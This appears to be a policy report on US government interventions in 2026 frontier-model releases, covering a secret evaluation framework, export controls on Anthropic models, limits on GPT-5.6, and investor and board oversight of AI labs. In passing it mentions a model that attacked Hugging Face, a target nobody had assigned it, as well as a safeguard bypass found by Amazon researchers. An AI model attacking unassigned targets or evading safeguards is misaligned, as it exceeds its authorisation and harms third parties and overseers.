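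The next day, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among them, and Nvidia also sent staff. People briefed on the meetings described the framework's contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

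If that account is right, the framework is narrower than the order, which applies to AI models in general and makes no exception for open models, whose weights anyone can download. An early review arguably matters more for an open model than for a closed one. A developer that finds a dangerous capability in a closed model after launch can restrict access or add a filter, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. Excluding open models would make more sense if officials thought those of mid-2026 were too weak to cross the threshold, or that a month of private access was impractical for projects with no list of customers. The White House has not publicly given either reason.

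### Who objected to the secrecy

Three sources told Axios that the White House planned to show the framework's details only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Axios noted that the order does not require publication. The complaint quotes an unnamed official who conceded that the framework was unclassified but saw no reason to "broadcast" it "to everyone". Officials also told companies to expect a public event about the framework later in August, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

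People who disagree about AI regulation have objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, called the framework a rulebook for protecting the public and argued that it cannot work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thinks the administration is regulating too much, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported both criticisms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by 9 September a coalition of left- and right-leaning groups was asking for the framework to be published. Its headline objects that secrecy gives established companies a commercial advantage, since large developers have read the rules while the White House largely left open-source developers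 out of the preview.

Some of the criticism goes further than the evidence. Protect Democracy's case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), claims that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. Neither section 3 nor the known contents of the framework give it that power. Thierer's phrase "de facto" is more defensible, because a developer has to consider how officials might use their other powers if it refuses. By mid-June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) was describing a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Publishing the framework would at least let outsiders check whether it contains any penalty or pressure.

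Secrecy may also discourage companies from taking part in the framework, which relies on volunteers. Semafor reported that some in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it.

### The lawsuit and the government's reasons

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on 1 September, seeking an injunction to speed up disclosure. Its lawyers argued that each new model could go through a review whose rules the public had never seen. They also pointed out that OpenAI and two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face attack within about six weeks, while the government had not said whether its own review tested for anything similar.

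The order's benchmarks measure how well a model can hack, but they don't have to measure whether it would attack a target that nobody had assigned to it, which was a large part of the problem in July.

In mid-September the two sides agreed to narrow the request to four kinds of record. ONCD answered on 30 October. It refused to release anything, despite the September agreement, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) went through the letter and the accompanying index, which describes each record without revealing it. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all:

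- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from 24 May, which the government cited as the record on legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 46 pages in total.

ONCD claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Protect Democracy wanted to know the procedure, the terms of participation and how officials choose partners, and had stated in its complaint that it was not asking for the benchmarks or the threshold. There is a good reason to keep those two secret, because a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which cyber skills worry the NSA.

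The national security exemption also protects only properly classified information, and in August an official had described the framework as unclassified. The two positions may not conflict, because an agency can sometimes classify a document after someone has requested it. The government would still have to show a court what in a seven-page procedure would be dangerous to release. It also claimed that it could not reasonably separate out any part of the records for release, which is hard to believe of the framework, since its basic definition has already appeared in the press.

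The government has a better argument for withholding the names of trusted partners. It told Protect Democracy that the names came from confidential customer lists companies had submitted to ONCD. A competitor could exploit such a list, and an attacker might use it to learn which organisations held an unusually powerful hacking tool. Neither danger would prevent the government from publishing the selection criteria or the number of partners.

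ONCD also relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. The Act seems a poor fit for rules that officials wrote themselves. ONCD's remaining grounds were the confidentiality of presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. These suit an unsigned draft order much better than a finished framework, although the protection for presidential communications can cover more than drafts.

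The public also cannot see which statute, if any, the White House relies on, because the draft order is still being withheld. A purely voluntary programme may need very little authority, since a company is free to show its model to officials who ask. The legal basis matters more if officials also decide who else may have the model. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds in the documents it reviewed in early November.

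The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, argues more broadly that the public should not have to accept the results of AI entirely on faith in institutions when it could have verifiable evidence. Publishing a summary of each review, without the scores, would partly address this objection.

### Is anyone using it?

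The best evidence of use comes from the index that the government produced to justify its refusal. The 28 messages date from 25 June to 17 September and, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". Twenty-seven are emails, and one is a letter from the Commerce Department. So officials and developers have used at least the trusted-partner step, and they were still using it after the framework was complete.

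The index also suggests that developers send ONCD a list of customers and the government replies with the names it has cleared. The order describes the two sides as collaborating to select partners, but clearing names gives officials more control than "collaborating" suggests, though a developer could still decline to take part. The process also favours organisations that are already customers of a large AI company. A small open-source project with good security researchers might never get on to a list.

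The first message came five weeks before officials finished the framework, so they were clearing partners before the written rules were complete. This was probably connected to the June disputes over particular models.

GPT-6 Astra is a likely candidate for review. OpenAI had seen the framework in draft and attended the August meeting, and it released Astra in September, while the messages were still going out. The model was closed and strong at hacking, so it fits the reported definition. But ONCD's letter does not specify which models the framework covers, and even a confirmed submission would leave the more important facts unknown: whether the NSA's director designated Astra, how long the agencies had it, and whether OpenAI changed anything because of their findings. UK AISI, by contrast, published a finding about Astra's behaviour within weeks of the launch.

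More recent announcements concern other arrangements. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force declared that developers must report security incidents involving their models. CNA reported that on 3 December the signatories of the September accord also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The White House has published the accord's dates, but it has not published any deadline for developers under the testing framework, if one exists.

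### The request to keep models from UK AISI

In August it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply. By September, UK AISI was losing early access to American models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

A possible explanation emerged on 11 October. The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI before release, but had now reversed that decision, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

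The request would account for Anthropic's unexplained refusal to hand over Mythos 5.1. It is less consistent with the case of Astra, which UK AISI tested before its public release. OpenAI may have given the institute access before the request arrived, or officials may have made an exception.

Nothing in section 3 supports such a request. The order does not stop a developer that gives the US government a model for 30 days from giving it to a British institute on the same day. OpenAI and Anthropic could lawfully have ignored the officials, but they had seen in June how quickly the administration could restrict a model.

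The administration may have wanted to finish its own tests first, or to limit the number of places a powerful model could leak from. Some of the harm fell on the American public. CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments in June, so UK AISI was the main government source of independent findings about new American models. While the request stood, a developer that complied would launch its model before any government institute likely to publish its results had examined it. Since the reversal, developers can again share models with UK AISI without going against the White House, but they are not obliged to.

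## When have government requests changed who could use a new model?

American officials had tried to influence who could use new models earlier in 2026, before the request to keep UK AISI from testing them. In April they objected when Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, and in June they asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Officials did not publicly cite a legal power in either case. Between these two events, the Commerce Department used export-control law against two other Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

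| Model | Who intervened | Legal authority | What the company had planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | White House officials | None cited in public | Add about 70 organisations to the first 50 or so | About 150 joined on 2 June, five weeks after the objection became public |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | White House, Treasury and Commerce officials, then the Commerce Secretary by letter | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and export regulations | Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected partners, from 9 June | Both went offline on 12 June; Mythos 5 began returning on 26 June and Fable 5 returned on 1 July |
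| GPT-5.6 | Two White House offices, then the Commerce Secretary by phone | None cited in public | A full public launch | About 20 partners had access from 26 June, and the public from 9 July |

### Mythos Preview and the longer list of partners

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview before any official is known to have asked it to. When it announced the model on 7 April, it gave access to only about 50 organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company wanted defenders to repair their systems before it was released more widely. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia were among the first partners, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion* (2026). Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported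 that some federal agencies wanted to join them, even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military use.

Anthropic then proposed adding about 70 organisations. On 29 April, an unnamed official said the White House opposed the plan, according to Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The Wall Street Journal reported that one reason was officials' fear that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without hindering the government's own use of the model. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). If the Journal was right, the White House was partly protecting the government's interests as a customer.

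Officials also had security reasons. A small group in a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and adding more partners could give outsiders more ways to reach the model. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* described a related worry that China might obtain the model and copy its abilities by distillation (training another model on its answers).

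The Washington Post reported a specific reason for that worry. According to Gizmodo's account of the report, *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, Anthropic showed officials a list of 111 organisations it planned to give access, then disclosed that roughly 50 others already had it. One of those was apparently a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration believed had ties to China. Anthropic revoked that company's access. The White House says it had threatened Anthropic with export controls over the matter, but a source close to Anthropic said it acted without needing a threat.

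On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 new organisations from more than 15 countries, twice as many as the White House had opposed in April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said the expansion followed several weeks of collaboration with partners, the security industry and the US government, and that every new member would have to meet its security requirements. Nobody has published which organisations officials objected to, so it is hard to tell how much they changed the list, apart from the South Korean company.

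The dispute may have delayed some organisations' access by about five weeks. The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, so the organisations still waiting probably missed some that they could have found in May. However, earlier access would not necessarily have led to earlier repairs because, Anthropic reported, checking and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them.

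### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI and others had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

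The administration apparently expected more than to be notified. Officials had told Anthropic that the release would be the first test of the new executive order, according to several sources cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The order's process was voluntary and still unfinished.

On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that his company's researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The warning was surprising because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Cai and Haslett (2026) reported in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* that, according to one person familiar with the discussions, Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening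 or the next morning.

The next day, senior officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details. In three calls, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke to officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Cairncross of ONCD. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and much less dangerous than one that defeated all the safeguards.

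People on the two sides disagree about whether Amodei refused to help. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, claimed Amodei had refused to either fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to the officials in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

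Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) reports that he lost access to the model at 9:59 p.m., as recorded by a script he ran that queried it about once a minute.

### What the order required

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explained that the Commerce Department often sends such letters to chip companies about specific Chinese customers. Lutnick's letter was far broader, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

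Export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office as well as a customer in Paris. Americans could still lawfully use the models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

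Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

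The law firm Mayer Brown accepted that the reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for the second ground. But that regulation concerns particular countries, and the firm knew of no precedent for using it to control access by every foreign person worldwide. The department had also never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

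A further legal problem is that Fable 5's users accessed the model remotely. They sent requests to Anthropic's computers and got answers back, without receiving a copy of the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software this way is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that at least some lawmakers thought the department still lacked the power to regulate it.

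Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. On 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) described the order as what appeared to be a significant new use of export controls. The department lifted the restrictions before the end of the month, so there was much less left for a court to undo.

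### What Anthropic agreed to

In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and to its own foreign employees. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use the model again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions.

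The letter also said that Anthropic had promised to cooperate with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these two models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick did not elaborate, and he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the controls ended, the company made four more detailed commitments:

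1. It would give government testers earlier access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, as well as to their safeguards, and assign its own technical staff to work with the testers.
2. It would promptly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it built in response.
3. It would set up teams and provide computing power for joint research.
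4. It would work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for frontier developers.

Anthropic probably discussed these commitments with officials before the controls ended, but neither side has published the terms of any settlement. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the additional safeguards as part of an agreement with the government. Anthropic had already been testing with government partners for nearly two years, so the commitments partly expanded existing work. None of the commitments gives officials a veto over a release or guarantees them a minimum testing period.

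### What the suspension cost and what it fixed

The public lost access to Fable 5 for almost 19 days. Anthropic had said the model was available to hundreds of millions of people. The approved American organisations lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and on 30 June Anthropic was still arranging access for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

The suspension interrupted defensive security work. Many companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, the security adviser Camille Stewart Gloster told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*). More than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

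Whether the danger justified these consequences depends on what the bypass let an attacker do that other models did not. Anthropic tested several less capable models, found that they could identify the same flaws, and concluded that the bypass had exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the response seemed disproportionate to the researchers' findings. A White House official said that the administration had consulted the NSA about the findings and felt that it had "proof". The NSA has not published an assessment, so the public evidence favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from Anthropic or from an expert it consulted.

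Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the order before Congress in July. He said the department had evaluated the risks and had not simply acted on a phone call. He pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to. An export licence application normally goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an is-informed letter doesn't have to.

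The order did lead to a fix. Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. But if weaker models could do the same work, blocking the technique did little to hinder an attacker. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and some users complained after the model returned. Anthropic could presumably have made the same fix while leaving Fable 5 online.

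### GPT-5.6 and the government's list

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while the restrictions on Anthropic were still in force. ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to limit the release while the administration built its testing framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

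Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. He wrote that OpenAI had told the government this was "not our preferred long term model", and he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick phoned Altman even after OpenAI had shared its plans for the limited release with senior officials. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Lutnick warned Altman not to release the model to the public without the government's approval.

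OpenAI began the preview on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5. About 20 partners received access, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz (2026). OpenAI described the government's role more mildly in public than Altman had in his memo. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said that the company was starting with a small group at the government's request and had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Sharing a list could mean only notifying officials, whereas letting them approve each customer gives them a veto. Altman's complaint on X suggests that officials had a veto. He wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access*.

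OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, so the restriction lasted 13 days, about as long as Altman had predicted. Until then, developers, businesses and security professionals outside the approved group had to wait, as did OpenAI's partners abroad.

On the day of the public release, Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its discussions with the administration. He described a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Lutnick and Bessent but did not specify the changes, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). The changes could have been important repairs to the safeguards or minor changes to the launch plan, so outsiders cannot judge whether 13 days of restricted access made GPT-5.6 safer.

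Even a well-run preview would have reduced only some of the risks. Limiting the number of customers can keep a model away from criminals and give defenders a short head start, but it would not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in one of OpenAI's own tests.

### How the order changed later requests

The order against Anthropic made it much more credible that a company could lose its launch by refusing a request. In April, before the order, Anthropic had publicly disputed the reported reason for the White House's objection and later admitted more partners than it had originally proposed. In late June, shortly after the government effectively took Anthropic's main product offline within a day of a warning, OpenAI accepted restrictions that its chief executive openly disliked. The order may not be the only reason the two companies responded differently, since their models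 were also different and OpenAI said it saw the preview as the best route to a wider release.

Officials encouraged other companies to draw this conclusion. On 13 June, one told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, though the executive order did not require this. Another person familiar with the matter called the arrangement a "de-facto licensing regime". In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next frontier developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they didn't follow the order's voluntary process.

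That answer makes it hard to take the word "voluntary" at face value. The letter to Anthropic did not explain in detail what was wrong with Fable 5, so another developer could not easily work out how to avoid a similar letter, and the safest course was to ask officials first.

The threat was stronger because Anthropic and OpenAI had both confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Bove pointed out that investors in Anthropic would have to worry about the government turning off its models whenever it liked. The government's legal position may be weak, given the problem of remote access, but the threat can still work because a company could lose weeks of sales and frighten investors before a court ruled in its favor.

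### When does a request become coercion?

Critics object that officials can use such requests to get what they would otherwise have to justify in a formal process. Due process generally means the government gives a person notice, reasons and a chance to respond before it takes something away. Anthropic could argue its case by phone, but it said officials had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI's customers had even less chance to respond, because nobody published the criteria for approving them.

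The Supreme Court considered threats disguised as requests in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had pressed insurers to cut ties with it because she disliked its views. According to the complaint, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that, if these claims were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not punish or suppress its speech by threatening third parties with government action.

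Courts distinguish threats from persuasion by looking at the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Lutnick's reported call to Altman looks coercive on several of these points. He controlled the power the department had used against Anthropic two weeks earlier, and he reportedly told Altman not to launch without approval. Kessler later mentioned the consequences publicly.

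But *Vullo* protects speech, and it is unsettled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. A company would also have to show that officials wanted to suppress or punish expression, although officials said their purpose was to prevent cyberattacks. Anthropic might have a better argument than OpenAI, because its public disputes with the administration could suggest that officials were punishing its opinions. Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks rejected any connection.

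*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows why a customer would find it hard to sue over an informal request. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts, many of them about COVID-19 or elections. The Court ruled 6 to 3 that they lacked standing, the personal stake needed to bring a case, so it did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. They had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had probably caused the removals, or that the same was likely to happen to them again.

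A customer shut out of Mythos Preview would also struggle to prove that the government was the cause, since Anthropic had limited access before the White House objected. A GPT-5.6 customer could prove this more easily, because OpenAI said publicly that it had restricted the launch at the government's request. But the restriction ended after 13 days, and a customer seeking a court order against future requests would have to show that another was likely to harm them. OpenAI would have less trouble establishing standing, but it needed the officials' goodwill for its next launch. Legion LegalTech could at least challenge a written order with stated legal grounds.

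Defenders of official discretion reply that formal procedures can be too slow and too public for this kind of danger. If a bypass did open up Mythos 5's full abilities, criminals could use it while lawyers prepared for a hearing, and a detailed public explanation might teach others the technique. Some evidence may also come from intelligence sources that the government has to protect. Even *The Once and Future Fable 3*, which ridicules the case against Fable 5, accepts that the White House needs the power to take a model offline for a good reason and deserves some deference when it declares an emergency.

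This is a good argument for acting within hours on 12 June, if officials honestly believed the danger was severe, but it is a weaker defence of what followed. The government had two weeks to decide who could use Mythos 5 again, but DW reported that it still did not explain how it chose the organisations. GPT-5.6 had not yet been released publicly, and officials had time to write down their concerns and the conditions for approval. They could have published those conditions while keeping the technical evidence secret.

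Mayer Brown suggested one way to use existing law to let companies know before a launch whether they need a licence. Once the Commerce Department knows which technical features worry it, it could list them in a temporary category of export controls that applies to every developer. The department could still use a private letter in an emergency. However, a court might decide that export law does not cover remote access at all.

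## How do funders, commercial partners and boards influence AI companies?

Investors, commercial partners and directors can intervene while an AI company is still deciding what to build and how to pay for it. Government officials usually don't see a frontier model until it is nearly finished.

Money can buy a funder several kinds of influence. A board seat gives it a vote and access to information outsiders never see. A veto lets it block particular decisions, such as a sale of the company, without running the business. A funder can also attach conditions to its money and pay in stages, which gives the company a reason to keep meeting the conditions. These tools work best before the company has the money. A funder that has paid in full can complain or sue, but it has no more money to withhold, and a successful company can usually find other investors.

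Dependence on outside funding can also weaken oversight. Investors waiting for a return want the product to launch, and directors who need their money for computing power will find it hard to defy them.

### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, to be paid in equal amounts over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that, as part of the arrangement, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the laboratory's safety and governance work jointly with another director. OpenAI's staff reviewed this explanation before Open Philanthropy published it.

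By early 2018, after Elon Musk left OpenAI's board, Karnofsky was one of four directors, according to an OpenAI post about its funders. The other three, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had all helped found OpenAI. Karnofsky could raise concerns and see internal plans, but he needed to persuade at least two of them to win a vote.

Some critics thought Open Philanthropy had made a bad bargain. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else from the deal, namely a respected funder's endorsement of it as a safety project. The money probably did matter to OpenAI, since it later put all the donations to its non-profit at about $130 million. But Hoffman identified a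 real drawback of this kind of oversight, which is that a funder that joins a board to restrain a company also makes the company look more responsible, whether or not the restraint works.

It is hard to tell what Karnofsky's board seat changed, because directors deliberate in private and his influence would have worked mostly through persuasion. The grant behind it soon lost importance, as Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, more than 30 times the grant. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the three years of grant payments had ended. By then his wife, Daniela Amodei, had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, a competitor.

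### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, sought safeguards from Google, which bought it in January 2014 for more than $500 million. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported the purchase and Google's agreement to set up an ethics board. DeepMind's founders had good reason to ask then, because Facebook also wanted the company and they could still refuse to sell.

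The agreement may have given the board quite strong formal powers. Hodson (2019) reported in *DeepMind and Google* that a contract gave the board, whose members included DeepMind's founders, control over any artificial general intelligence (AGI) DeepMind built. AGI roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. DeepMind had not built such a system, so the board's main power remained unused.

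Outsiders could not check what the board did in the meantime. The Guardian reported that DeepMind consistently refused to say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. The newspaper asked several times and got one answer on the record. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, said that DeepMind had convened the board and that it was an internal body that discussed confidential matters. No decision by the board is publicly known.

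DeepMind's leaders also negotiated with Google for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-off and a legal structure like those non-profits use. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, concluded that such structures made no financial sense for Google, which was still covering DeepMind's losses. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Slashdot (2021). Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

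DeepMind had real bargaining power only before Google bought it. Afterwards Google paid for its computers and researchers, so the founders could do little except argue or resign.

### Microsoft and the Deployment Safety Board

By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied its computing power and sold products built on its models. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft wrote in October 2023 that the companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or a later deployment. The board reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4.

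At least once, Microsoft tested an OpenAI model without the safety board's prior review. In June 2024, Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Roose that the board had not approved the test and did nothing to stop a wider launch after learning of it. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that it had included an early version of what became GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

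OpenAI's leaders also seem to have treated the review loosely. The journalist Keach Hagey describes two incidents in *The Optimist*, her 2025 book about Altman. In the first, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. In the second, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had decided GPT-4 Turbo did not need a review. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer did not know where Altman had got that idea.

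The India test was small, and there is no public evidence that it hurt anyone, but it exposes a basic weakness in the arrangement. The review depended on each company submitting its own plans, and both wanted the products to launch. If Microsoft skipped the review, OpenAI's practical remedy was to confront the company that provided its money and computers. OpenAI is not known to have imposed any penalty.

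### OpenAI's board and the five days in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had the strongest legal position of any overseer discussed so far. They sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled the commercial company, and they owed their duty to the mission of making AGI benefit humanity. Investors, including Microsoft, had no vote in choosing them.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them owned stakes in the company and were about to sell some at a valuation of $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

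The directors had been entitled to make the decision, so no court overturned it, but they could not carry it through because the staff could leave and Microsoft could hire them. The board of a company with few fixed assets has much less power in practice than its charter grants it if the employees and the main investor are united against it.

The directors also handled the removal badly, so the episode doesn't prove that any such attempt would fail. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their authority but in haste. They had not warned important stakeholders, investigated fully or given Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety. A better-prepared board that explained its decision publicly and in detail might have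 kept the support of more staff.

Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about safety processes. Part-time directors who depend on the chief executive for their information will struggle to prepare a case against him.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

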